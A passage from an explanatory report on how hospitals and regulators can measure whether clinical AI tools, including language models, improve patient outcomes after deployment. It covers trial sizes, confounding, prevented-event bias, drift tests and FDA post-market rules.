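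A symptom score also gives some information about every patient, whereas a rare event gives almost none about most of them. A trial that randomises individual patients needs about 390 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores vary). It needs about 10,800 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1.5%.

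Some phone apps record results even more often. Ghosh and colleagues describe Oralytics, which decides twice a day whether to send a message encouraging someone to brush their teeth. A wireless toothbrush then records whether they did. HeartSteps similarly uses a fitness tracker to record whether people walk after a suggestion to be active. In both apps, each decision and its result arrive in one system with matching times, although the apps use learning algorithms rather than language models and measure behaviours rather than health outcomes.

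Questionnaires also have weaknesses. People who leave therapy stop providing scores, and they may leave because they feel better or because the treatment is not helping. Patients who like an app may rate their symptoms as less severe. Questionnaires are also harder to use in a general clinic, because no single one would suit both a patient with a cough and a patient with diabetes.

### Patients lost in the Kenyan trial

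The flow diagram published by Agweyu and colleagues shows how many patients a well-funded study can lose between the visit and the result.

| Stage of the trial | Patients |
|---|---|
| Eligible and agreed to take part | 10,591 |
| Could not be matched to the electronic record | −13 |
| Saw officers from both groups | −306 |
| Saw an officer who had not agreed to take part | −570 |
| Withdrew | −11 |
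| Lost to follow-up | −90 |
| Saw more than one officer from the same group | −254 |
| Included in the main analysis | 9,347 |

The analysis left out 1,244 patients, almost 12% of those who had agreed to take part. The researchers excluded 1,130 of them because of who had treated them, which was affected by shift changes, patients' preferences for a particular officer, and review visits where patients saw someone new. Hardly any patients were lost because of matching, and few because of follow-up.

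Mixed care would be far more common on a hospital ward, where a patient may see a dozen doctors and nurses in a few days, some using the tool and some not. Noori and colleagues note that a model's use is harder to connect to one clinician in such teams than in an outpatient clinic. If a hospital excluded every patient with mixed care, it might have few left, and those would tend to be the ones with short, simple stays.

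The trial also had advantages that an ordinary clinic lacks. All 16 clinics belonged to the same organisation, research assistants enrolled patients in person, and people whom the team would be unable to contact for follow-up were ineligible. The trial still lost 90 patients to follow-up, and an ordinary clinic would probably lose a larger share.

Of those 90, 61 were in the group with the tool and 29 in the group without it. If treatment failed for them at the usual rate of about 2%, they would add only two failures to the 196 in the analysis. But some may have been unreachable by telephone because they were in hospital or had died, so the rate among them could have been higher. With so few failures overall, a dozen missed failures in one group would have noticeably changed the result.

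### Following enough people to see a rare event

Studying rare outcomes requires far more patients than research assistants can telephone. The Apple Heart Study, which Marco Perez and colleagues published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2019, instead recruited people through an app on their own phones, and 419,297 joined within eight months. It tested whether a smartwatch could detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes. Like researchers monitoring a language model, the team needed to connect a program's output, here a warning about an irregular pulse, to a medical finding in the person who received it.

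Of the more than 400,000 people in the study, 2,161 (about 0.5%) received a warning. The study offered them a video consultation and posted many of them a patch that records the heartbeat for up to a week. 450 people returned a patch with usable data, and 34% of them had atrial fibrillation. The study therefore had a confirmed result for about a fifth of the people who received a warning.

The first step was easy because it ran automatically on the watch and phone. Most of the people who dropped out did so later, when they had to wear something and post it back. A trial of the Kenyan tool with the 139,000 patients that Bilal Mateen thinks are necessary would have to find most deaths and hospital admissions in existing records. It would have to limit telephone calls and expert review to a sample, or to events already found in the records.

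## Telling the model's effect apart from everything else

Records that link a model's outputs to patient outcomes don't show whether the model caused those outcomes. Doctors tend to use a tool for particular patients, and hospitals usually change something else when they introduce one, so a difference in outcomes may be due to the patients or the other changes. Tools that give warnings are also hard to evaluate because a correct warning can lead staff to prevent the predicted event, which makes the warning look like a false alarm.

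### Clinicians choose when to use the model

Suppose a hospital gives its doctors a chat tool that has no effect on patients. Of its 10,000 patients, 2,000 have complicated illnesses and a 10% chance of admission within a month. The other 8,000 have a 1% chance. Doctors use the tool for 60% of the patients with complicated illnesses and 10% of the others.

| | Complicated patients | Other patients | Admitted within a month |
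|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor used the tool | 1,200 | 800 | 128 of 2,000 (6.4%) |
| Doctor did not use it | 800 | 7,200 | 152 of 8,000 (1.9%) |

Patients are more than three times as likely to go into hospital when the doctor has used the tool, although the tool did nothing. If analysts compared complicated patients only with each other, the difference would disappear. But they can do that only if they can tell from the record who was complicated, and a doctor may use the tool because of a worry she never writes down. The bias can also make a tool look better than it is, as it may have done in the early study of Limbic Care, where patients who chose the app were perhaps more motivated.

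Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing patients according to whether their clinician had access to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues did this in the Kenyan trial, counting every patient of an officer with the tool as exposed to it, whether or not the officer read the advice. But this method dilutes the measured effect. If doctors use a tool in only a fifth of visits, the average effect of access is a fifth of the effect in those visits. The trial would then need about 25 times as many patients as if doctors used the tool in every visit, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the average effect.

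### Other changes at the same time

RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, introduced automatic alerts based on the Epic Deterioration Index, which is a predictive tool, not a language model. Every 15 minutes, the index recalculates each inpatient's risk of serious decline from vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age. When a patient reaches the highest risk category, the software alerts a rapid response team, which brings critical care specialists to the bedside.

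Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* describes a 2026 *NEJM AI* study of the alerts in 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. After the hospitals introduced the alerts, the share of high-risk patients who died fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. Rapid response teams saw patients in 37.5% of high-risk stays, up from 25.3%, while transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

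The increase in team visits plausibly explains the fall in hospital deaths, but it is hard to know how much of that fall to credit to the software. The crude death rates imply a 24% fall in the odds of death, but the fall was 18% after the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were. About a quarter of the apparent improvement therefore came from differences between the earlier and later patients. The adjustment could not remove any differences that nobody had recorded.

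The hospitals had also trained their staff and set up new procedures. RWJBarnabas Health attributes the lower death rate to training, greater awareness and alerts together. Stephen O'Mahony, one of the study's senior authors, said the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm". According to Becker's Hospital Review, the group was also finishing its hospitals' move to Epic's record system when it began validating the tool in 2023.

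A new record system or better training could lower the death rate among high-risk patients without saving anyone. If nurses start taking vital signs more often, they will catch more brief abnormal readings, and more mildly ill patients may count as high-risk. The death rate in the high-risk group would then fall because the group included more of these patients. Counting deaths among all inpatients would guard against this, but it would make any real benefit harder to see.

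*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* evaluates the same index with a stronger design, regression discontinuity, in four general medicine units at one academic hospital between January 2021 and November 2022. If alerts start at a score of 60, for example, patients who score 59 and 60 are almost equally ill, but only those who score 60 trigger an alert. A jump in outcomes at the cut-off is then good evidence that the alert caused it, because training and new record systems affect patients on both sides. The result applies only to patients near the cut-off. The method also needs a numerical score, which a language model that answers in prose does not normally produce.

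### The clinician between the output and the patient

A language model that advises clinicians can help a patient only through what a clinician does. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) propose measuring how a model changes clinicians' decisions separately from how those decisions change outcomes.

In a hypothetical clinic, a model gives useful new advice in 10 of every 100 visits. Clinicians act on half of it, and acting on it prevents a treatment failure one time in ten. The tool then prevents one failure in every 200 visits, lowering a failure rate of 2.0% to 1.5%. If clinicians act on only a fifth of the same advice, the rate falls to 1.8%. The model is equally good in both cases, but the second benefit would be far harder to detect in a trial.

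When a trial finds no clear benefit, the model's advice may have been poor, clinicians may have ignored it, or they may have had no effective treatment to offer. Records of what clinicians saw and did can help separate these explanations, as the panel's review of red warnings did in Kenya. In their report of the *JAMA* meeting, Angus and colleagues argue that an evaluation always tests the software together with its user interface and the training users receive. A hospital that buys the same model but skips the training is therefore using something different from what the researchers tested.

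Clinicians can also hide a model's faults by correcting them, as the nurse did with the furosemide dose in the drafted reply. If the clinic later gave her job to someone less experienced, errors the model had been making all along could start to harm patients.

### Correct warnings that look wrong

Hospitals usually check a prediction by waiting to see whether the event happens, but this stops working once somebody acts on the prediction. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) gives the example of TREWS, a sepsis warning system that estimates a patient's chance of septic shock under standard care alone. If a warning leads doctors to give extra treatment, which researchers call a confounding medical intervention, nobody can observe what would have happened under standard care.

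In a hypothetical hospital with 1,000 patients, software flags 100 of them as likely to develop sepsis. Without extra treatment, 50 of the 100 would develop it. After the hospital turns on the warnings, doctors treat all 100 early and prevent 40 of the 50 cases.

| | Warnings hidden | Warnings shown and acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who develop sepsis | 50 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Other patients who develop sepsis | 10 of 900 | 10 of 900 |
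| Warnings that look correct | 50% | 10% |
| Sepsis cases that the software flagged | 50 of 60 (83%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |

The software is the same in both columns, but it scores worse on the usual measures in the second, where patients are much better off. Ansari and colleagues simulated this effect with a published model that makes predictions from patients' records. They altered the data as if clinicians were treating more of the flagged patients and the treatment was working more often. The model's apparent AUROC fell from a good 0.86 to 0.24, much worse than guessing, though its predictions had not changed. A hospital that relied on that figure might switch off a tool that was saving lives.

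A model can also look accurate while harming patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying patients. The centre uses a model to predict survival and treats only the patients expected to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose treatment are the ones it would have helped. They die sooner, as the model predicted, and the model looks as accurate as before or more so.

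van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, for a simple case with two groups of patients, that a model whose predicted risks match the observed rates both before and after its introduction is useless for treatment decisions. If the model had changed anyone's treatment in a way that mattered, some of the observed rates would have moved away from the predictions.

A language model's correct warning can look wrong if a doctor acts on it and prevents the harm. Suppose a model warns that a dose is too high, the doctor halves it, and the patient stays well. A reviewer who later looks for a drug reaction will find none and may record the warning as a false alarm.

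### Can statistics recover the prevented events?

Ansari and colleagues review several remedies. A hospital could withhold the model's output from a few randomly chosen patients and check its predictions against what happens to them. This gives an accurate answer, but it becomes hard to justify once clinicians rely on the tool and those patients may get worse care without it. The hospital could instead monitor outcomes directly, but these also change with the seasons and medical practice. Adding treatment to the prediction model as an input works only if the model also accounts for every reason why some patients got the treatment and others did not, which few prediction models do.

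Their own proposal is to estimate how many events the extra treatment prevented and add them back. The calculation starts with the model's effect on the overall event rate:

effect of the model = (effect of treatment × share of patients treated) after introduction − (effect of treatment × share of patients treated) before introduction

In the invented hospital, nobody received the early treatment before the warnings began, so the second part is zero. Afterwards doctors treated 10% of patients, and treatment lowered their risk of sepsis by 40 percentage points. The model's effect on the overall rate is therefore −0.40 × 0.10, or −0.04, which is four fewer cases per 100 patients. The share of warnings that were really correct is then:

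corrected share = observed share − (effect of the model ÷ share of patients flagged)

This gives 0.10 − (−0.04 ÷ 0.10), or 0.50, which matches the result with the warnings hidden. A similar formula restores the share of sepsis cases flagged to 83%. In simulations with a million patients and 100 clinicians, the corrected figures closely followed the true ones.

The method depends on knowing how well the treatment works, which is often the hardest thing to learn from hospital records. If analysts in the example believed that treatment lowered the risk by 30 points instead of 40, they would conclude that 40% of warnings were correct. Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test whether an unrecorded difference between treated and untreated patients has distorted the estimate. They also show that the error shrinks when the warnings change who gets the treatment but not how many do,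 as happens when an intensive care unit is always full.

The proposal seems most useful for a tool that predicts one event and prompts one well-studied treatment. The proposed method requires a yes-or-no outcome and a single prediction per patient, and it assumes that the tool affects care only when it raises an alert. Kenya's AI Consult would meet none of these conditions. It comments several times in a visit on any illness a patient might have, and its green signal could reassure an officer who would otherwise have looked again. For such a tool, it is still more reliable to compare patients whose clinicians had it with patients whose clinicians did not.

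### How many patients a comparison needs

A trial's power is the chance that it will find a statistically significant difference if a real one of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For an event that affects a share p₁ of patients without the tool and p₂ with it, the number needed in each arm is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual two-sided test at the 5% level and the 0.84 from 80% power. If treatment fails for 2.0% of patients and the tool reduces this to 1.5%, the part in square brackets is 0.0344 and the squared difference is 0.000025, so n is about 10,800. Because the difference is squared, an effect half as large needs roughly four times as many patients.

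If a trial randomises clinicians, n must be multiplied by the factor introduced earlier, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With m = 90 patients per clinician and an assumed correlation of ρ = 0.01 between the outcomes of one clinician's patients, the factor is 1 + 89 × 0.01 = 1.89.

| Treatment failures fall from 2.0% to | Per arm, randomising patients | Per arm, randomising clinicians | Total, randomising clinicians |
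|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 2,300 | 4,400 | 8,800 |
| 1.5% | 10,800 | 20,400 | 40,800 |
| 1.8% | 73,000 | 138,000 | 276,000 |

The Kenyan trial, with 9,347 patients in its main analysis, was about the right size to detect the effect in the first row. Agweyu and colleagues had set a target of 9,000 patients, assuming a factor of 1.5 and a 10% loss to follow-up. But their best estimate of the tool's effect was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, which corresponds to the second row. If that is the true effect, the trial had about a 30% chance of detecting it and would have needed more than four times as many patients to detect it reliably.

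Adding more patients without more clinicians would not have been enough. With a correlation of 0.01 between patients of the same clinician, those patients provide at most as much information as 100 unrelated patients, however many the clinician sees. The 52 officers with the tool could therefore have provided the equivalent of at most 5,200 unrelated patients, well short of the 10,800 needed. A larger trial would need several hundred clinicians, which means recruiting other organisations.

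During the trial, its sponsor, the health organisation PATH, hired two academics to calculate how many patients a study of serious events, such as deaths and hospital admissions, would need. They found that detecting a modest difference would require more than 100,000 patients, and the people running the trial decided not to extend it.

Trials need fewer patients when those patients are sicker. In the Kenyan clinics, where treatment fails for 2.0% of patients, a trial that randomises patients needs 73,000 per arm to detect a one-tenth reduction in failures. Among patients like those in New Jersey, where 23.1% died before the alerts were introduced, it needs about 5,000 per arm to detect a one-tenth reduction in deaths. A hospital that wants evidence about deaths should therefore start on the wards with the highest death rates, even if the model is mostly used elsewhere.

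### What each study design can show

| Design | What it can show | Main weakness | Cost and speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomising patients | The tool's effect, with the fewest patients | Clinicians may carry habits from one group to the other | High if staff must follow up each patient |
| Randomising clinicians or sites | The effect of giving clinicians the tool | Needs more patients and many clinicians | High; often a year or more |
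| Staggered rollout in random order | The effect, while every site eventually gets the tool | Analysts must separate it from changes over time | Moderate; as long as the rollout |
| Rapid A/B test | Which of two versions does better | Rare outcomes still need large numbers | Low once the software can randomise |
| Before-and-after comparison | Whether outcomes changed | Anything else that changed could be the cause | Low; uses existing records |
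| Matched comparison | Whether similar patients fared differently | Differences that nobody recorded | Low to moderate; needs a skilled analyst |
| Silent running | What the model would have advised | Cannot show any effect on patients | Low, but delays the tool's use |

Angus and colleagues note that researchers have tested few AI tools in randomised trials. These trials are slow and expensive, and usually examine one or two treatments in one setting. A general-purpose model might need a separate trial for each of its uses. Measuring outcomes can cost more than developing the tool, so some evaluations never happen, and others take place only in academic hospitals that have the staff to run them.

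Randomising patients suits a tool that patients use themselves, such as the app in Limbic's later trial, because no clinician can carry habits from one group to the other. For most other tools, a staggered rollout is a practical compromise. Few hospital systems introduce software everywhere on the same day, so drawing lots for the order adds little to the cost. RWJBarnabas Health tried its alerts at one hospital and then quickly extended them to the other ten. If it had spaced out those ten start dates and chosen their order at random, researchers could have compared hospitals with and without the alerts in the same months, making it much easier to separate the alerts' effect from other changes.

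In an A/B test, software randomly assigns each user or case to one of two versions and compares the results. Angus and colleagues note that many other industries, including insurance, routinely test their digital tools this way, while health systems rarely do so even for their business operations. They suggest that managers may expect people to dislike experiments, or may believe that randomised data are unnecessary or too hard to get. A hospital could, for example, compare two prompts for drafting discharge letters and count how many patients attend their follow-up appointments. Some of these tests would need patients' consent. Randomising by software makes it cheap to add each extra patient, but the test still needs the same number of patients.

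Analysts can use existing records to estimate a tool's effect. They can pair each patient whose doctor used the tool with a similar patient whose doctor did not, or look for cases where something close to chance determined who had access. Angus and colleagues warn that these methods often require considerable statistical skill and extra data, such as details of how each clinic uses the tool. In the chat tool example, matching on age and diagnosis would help a little, but not if the doctor used the tool because of a worry she hadn't recorded.

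Unlike the other designs, silent running lets a hospital check the model's predictions against outcomes the model has not influenced, because nobody acts on its output to prevent the predicted events. McKinney and colleagues describe silent running as a middle tier of evidence, above tests on old data and below a randomised comparison with ordinary care.

Researchers can also run the tool silently inside a trial. In a trial of CONCERN, an early warning system based on nurses' notes and observations, the software ran for both groups but notified clinicians in only one, according to the registry entry on Syfrah. Korom and colleagues did the same in Kenya to count warnings. Researchers can then compare only the patients in each group who triggered a warning, whether or not it was shown, and leave out the many visits that triggered none.

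Comparing only the visits where the tool raises a warning can make a trial much smaller. Suppose a tool lowers treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.5% overall, but raises a warning in only 40% of visits and has its whole effect there. If the failure rate in those visits is also 2.0% without the tool, the tool must lower it to 0.75%. Detecting that drop takes about 1,400 flagged patients per arm, or 3,400 visits instead of 10,800, before allowing for clustering. The comparison is fair only while the tool flags the same sort of patient in both arms. As officers in Kenya learned to avoid some warnings, the patients who still triggered one would gradually have become different from those in the other arm.

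### Results that arrive after the model has changed

The Kenyan trial enrolled patients until 16 July 2025. The researchers submitted their paper in December, and the journal accepted it on 2 June 2026. According to ReachMD, the journal published it later that month, 11 months after enrolment ended. The trial's tool ran on GPT-4o. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-5 and further models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, which McKinney and colleagues used to draw a figure for their October primer. Agweyu and colleagues call their results a benchmark for a particular time and expect newer models to reason better.

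At the rate the Kenyan team enrolled patients, a larger trial would need about a year to enroll 40,800 patients and almost seven years to enroll 276,000.

How quickly a trial's result goes out of date depends on what limited the model's benefit. In the Kenyan trial, most of the advice behind red warnings was sound, but officers seldom followed it fully and many patients would have recovered anyway. A newer model would not directly change what officers do or how ill their patients are. It could help more if it spotted dangerous conditions that GPT-4o missed or explained its advice more persuasively, but the trial still gives a reasonable idea of the obstacles it would face.

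McKinney and colleagues recommend fixing the model version for the length of an evaluation. This makes the result easier to interpret, though the supplier may soon withdraw the version being tested. If the supplier updates the model during the trial, the result is an average across two versions. Analysts can compare results before and after the update, but each period will have fewer patients.

Researchers could get results sooner by accepting less complete data. Korom and colleagues published their study in July 2025, three months after the last visit, but most patients had not answered the follow-up calls. Angus and colleagues suggest trials built into the record system and platform trials, which stay open while researchers add new treatments and drop old ones. In a platform trial of language models, researchers could add each new version as another arm, alongside a shared group without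 the tool, instead of setting up a new study.

Another way to save time is to track an earlier outcome. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* gives the example of an algorithm that predicts 30-day survival. A hospital can check how well it predicts five-day survival and treat any decline as a "canary", an early sign of a possible problem. Five-day survival is closely related to 30-day survival, so it is a safer substitute than a reviewer's rating of a note. This check would still miss a problem that affects only later deaths.

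### Detecting drift without waiting for outcomes

Even a good trial tests a tool with the patients and software of its time, so a hospital needs to know when these have changed enough to put the result in doubt. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that hospitals should replace occasional manual checks with formal hypothesis tests. Each test compares a sample of data from before the tool was introduced with a later one, and raises an alarm if they differ by more than chance would easily explain had both come from the same distribution. The hospital sets the acceptable false alarm rate in advance, commonly at 5%.

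Suppose 10% of a clinic's patients were over 75 before it introduced a tool, and 15% are now. With 1,000 patients in each sample, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 1,000 comparisons, so the clinic can be confident that its mix of patients has changed. Other tests compare whole distributions or many measurements at once, but they generally need more data.

Dolin and colleagues distinguish several kinds of change, which differ in whether a hospital needs to know the outcomes to detect them.

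| Change | Example | Are outcomes needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift: different inputs, with the same link between inputs and outcomes | Older patients, new laboratory equipment | No |
| Label shift: the outcome becomes more or less common | Flu season | Yes for a direct test; software can estimate the size of the shift without them |
| Concept drift: the same inputs now lead to different outcomes | A new treatment or guideline | Yes |
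| Worse performance | The model makes more mistakes | Yes |

Without data on outcomes, a hospital can detect changes in its patients or data, but it can't tell whether the model now works less well for those patients. A model may work just as well when more of the patients are over 75. It may also fail because of a new treatment guideline, even if the patients look the same as before.

In Dolin and colleagues' performance test, the hospital sets a tolerance, τ, for how far a score such as accuracy may fall. The test raises an alarm only if there is good evidence that the score has fallen by more than τ. The tolerance prevents alarms over trivial differences, which are easy to detect in a large enough sample. A separate test detects changes in how errors are distributed, so it could reveal that the model has become worse for patients with kidney disease and better for everyone else, even if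 its average score is unchanged.

Hospitals would also have to account for the number of tests they run. A hospital that checked 20 measurements every week at the 5% significance level would get about one false alarm a week even if nothing had changed. Dolin and colleagues point to existing methods that limit false alarms across many repeated tests.

The performance test is vulnerable to the prevented-event problem. In the sepsis example, the share of warnings that look correct fell from 50% to 10% because doctors acted on them, so this success would show up in the test as a serious decline. Dolin and colleagues leave the analysis of causes to future work and recommend that hospitals also track treatment patterns and patient outcomes.

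The framework also excludes language models because they raise problems it does not cover, such as changing prompts and answers that vary from run to run. A hospital could still use parts of it to test whether the length of its patients' messages, the mix of questions or the rate of unsupported claims had changed since its last trial, and get an answer within days. If the test detected a change, the hospital could review a sample of outputs straight away and decide whether to repeat the trial.

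## What medical device and health IT rules require after release

Hospitals that test for drift or randomise a rollout usually do so by choice. The main legal duties to check a tool after its release come from medical device law, which covers only software that counts as a device. In the United States, this law does not cover many of the language models now in hospitals. The rules that apply mostly require manufacturers to look for faults and injuries, and very few require checks on whether patients are better off.

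### Which tools count as devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. By law, these include software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Because the definition depends on intended use, two products that run the same model can have different legal statuses if their makers sell them for different purposes.

In December 2016 Congress narrowed the definition of a medical device through the 21st Century Cures Act, which excluded five categories of software. One category covers software for electronic patient records that meets certain conditions and does not interpret the records to diagnose or treat anyone. This probably includes an AI scribe that only writes down what was said. Another covers clinical decision support software that meets four criteria. The FDA explains how it interprets these criteria in its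 guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), reissued on 29 January. The examples in the table come from this guidance and from a public briefing the FDA held in March.

| Criterion | Meets it | Fails it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors | Reads a radiologist's written report | Measures a suspected tumour on the scan |
| 2. Works from accepted medical information | Reads symptoms, a single blood result or a guideline | Uses information that nobody can trace to accepted sources |
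| 3. Supports a clinician's decision without directing it | Ranks several treatment options | Advises the patient |
| 4. Lets the clinician review the reasons, so that she need not rely mainly on the software | Shows its sources and leaves time to read them | Predicts a heart attack or stroke in the next 24 hours |

Software that fails any of the four criteria remains a device. A tool that gives a single answer instead of a list fails the third criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria. For example, software may recommend a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

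At the March briefing, published as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), Aneesh Deoras of the FDA said that a language model may meet the fourth criterion if it sufficiently enables clinicians to review the basis for its recommendations. He said the agency has no specific advice on which usability tests would show this, but may ask for them if it has doubts.

The fourth criterion relies on clinicians to catch the model's mistakes, but there is little evidence that they can. In the Nigerian study, health workers were only slightly better than chance at picking out the model's useful recommendations. American doctors have far more training and may do better, but a developer can usually claim the exclusion without measuring whether they do.

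| Tool | Likely status in the United States |
|---|---|
| AI scribe that only drafts a note | Not a device |
| Chat tool that gives clinicians treatment options and sources | Not a device if it meets all four criteria |
| Alarm for sepsis or stroke | Device |
| Software that predicts heart failure admissions from daily heart rate and blood pressure | Device |
| Chatbot sold to advise patients on their treatment | Device |
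| General-purpose chatbot | Outside FDA oversight so far, even if people ask it medical questions |

The FDA's rules probably would not cover the scribe that recorded the wrong drug history in the invented heart failure visit, but they would cover a program that tried to predict the patient's hospital stay. The law firm Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that excluded decision support software does not have to meet the FDA's device requirements before or after it goes on sale. Its maker therefore has no duty under device law to report injuries or monitor performance.

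As of autumn 2026, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none with generative AI, a government spokesperson told the trade publication MedTech Dive. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises device companies, told the publication that most generative AI tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for instance by sticking to administrative work. The duties the FDA imposes after release therefore apply to almost none of the language models that American hospitals now use, but they are the likely starting point for any future rules. W. Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, also argues that FDA standards can influence products the agency does not oversee (Price (2026), in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*).

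### What a device must show before and after clearance

Most AI devices reach the American market through 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. For software this often means similar accuracy on stored cases, and the manufacturer does not have to show that patients recover faster or live longer. Each product can then serve as the comparison for the next, so small differences add up. Price cites an AI system that finds abnormal brain tissue on CT scans. Its maker compared it with a system that finds abnormal breast tissue on MRI.

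Manufacturers often publish little evidence. Of the 903 AI devices the FDA authorised by August 2024, fewer than a third came with separate results for men and women, and fewer than a quarter with results by age. Of all recalls of AI devices, 43.4% came within a year of clearance, which suggests that testing before release misses problems that soon appear in practice.

Once a device is on sale, its manufacturer has to handle complaints, report certain harms and correct or recall faulty products. None of these duties requires it to compare patients treated with and without the device. Under Section 522 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA can order a manufacturer to collect further data, which could include patient outcomes. But according to Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, the FDA has said that this authority is limited and that it lacks the resources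 to use it much more widely.

In January 2025 the FDA also issued draft guidance on AI devices. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* quotes its advice that manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan". In FDA guidance, "should" marks a recommendation, so ignoring this advice would not by itself break the law. Such a plan would also measure the device's performance, which may stay steady whether or not patients benefit.

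### How adverse event reporting works

The FDA keeps reports of harm from medical devices in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to, usually within 30 days of learning of them. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Hospitals and nursing homes must report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

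Manufacturers send almost 97% of the reports, so the FDA depends on companies hearing about problems, usually from a hospital that noticed something had gone wrong and suspected the software.

Boris Babic and colleagues examined every report on AI devices in MAUDE from 2010 to 2023. As Price summarises their results, 98% of the reports concerned just five devices. Most described the problem only as a "malfunction". Many left out the date or location of the event, the reporter's occupation, or whether the reporter was a health professional. Without the date and location, nobody can tell whether a failure came before or after a software update, or whether one hospital's set-up is to blame.

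Reports were concentrated in five devices, so the database contained almost nothing about the hundreds of other AI devices on the market. Those five were not necessarily the most dangerous. They may have had more users, or makers who reported more conscientiously.

Price cites another analysis, which found that most reports on AI devices described technical faults, but that problems with how people used the software were four times as likely to involve harm to a patient. Manufacturers are least able to see these usage problems from their own logs. Reports can also come too late to help. Almost a third of MAUDE reports on devices of all kinds arrive after the deadline, and most of those are more than six months late.

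### Why reports of harm cannot measure outcomes

Better reporting would fix the missing dates and locations in MAUDE, but the database would still lack a count of how often each device was used, so nobody could calculate a rate of harm. It also has no information on patients whose clinicians did not have the device, so nobody could tell how many of the reported injuries would have happened anyway.

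Reporting also depends on someone recognising an individual failure. Suppose a decision support tool raises the share of patients admitted to hospital from 2.0% to 2.2%. Among 100,000 patients, that means 200 extra admissions, which is a serious harm. But 2,000 patients would have been admitted without the tool, and nothing in the records distinguishes the other 200 from them. Doctors would therefore have no reason to report any of the extra admissions.

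If a tool instead lowered the rate to 1.8%, nobody could identify the 200 patients who stayed well because of it, and MAUDE has no place to record them.

Reports are still useful for unusual failures with an obvious cause, such as software that attaches one patient's results to another patient's record. One clear report of such a failure can justify a recall. For common events such as falls and readmissions, a hospital needs the comparisons that reporting systems leave out.

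### Changes that a manufacturer plans in advance

A manufacturer normally has to send the FDA a new application before making a significant change to a device. This would be slow for software that changes often. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer describe future changes in its first application, along with how it will make them and test their effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application. Such plans appeared as early as 2020, before Congress formally authorised them.

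The plan can cover only some changes. Price describes a program that helps clinicians assess skin lesions from smartphone photographs. Its maker could use a plan to add new phone cameras that meet set specifications, after testing them. The maker could not use the plan to start selling the program directly to patients, because that would change the intended use. The FDA has not yet authorised any AI device that adjusts its own parameters while in use.

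For a language model, a plan might cover a move to a newer version. A hypothetical plan could let the maker of a tool that warns about dangerous doses switch versions if the new one catches at least 95% of the dangerous doses in 2,000 stored cases, with no more false alarms than before. A new version could meet both conditions but give more persuasive explanations, which doctors may check less carefully. Testing on stored cases would not detect that change in doctors' behavior. The plan controls changes in the output but does not measure their effect on patients unless the manufacturer adds a test for it.

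The device maker may not control the change, because many products run on another company's model. A hospital can also alter a tool's answers by changing the documents the model searches. The plan works well only if the device maker learns of such changes in time to test them.

### The FDA's questions about real-world performance

In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in use. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledged that developers test many devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". The agency asked what data people use for monitoring, such as health records, device logs or patients' reports. It also asked how they respond to declining performance and which methods work best for using clinical outcomes to update the model.

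The request created no duties, and comments closed on 1 December 2025. On 18 August 2026 the FDA followed it with a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers risk, testing before release and monitoring afterwards. Like the request, the paper is neither guidance nor draft guidance.

The law firm Covington summarises the proposals in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA would judge risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting on its own, and by what would happen if someone relied on a wrong answer. A tool that summarises a leaflet would need less evidence than one that changes a dose. Covington notes that the FDA's discussion paper does not specify how much evidence each level of risk requires or settle which tools count as devices.

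Testing before release would resemble how medical schools assess trainee doctors, with benchmarks first and then some confirmation in clinical settings. That confirmation could come from silent running, expert review of real cases or a prospective study. The law firm Hall Render writes in *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) that the FDA does not suggest every generative AI device would need a prospective trial.

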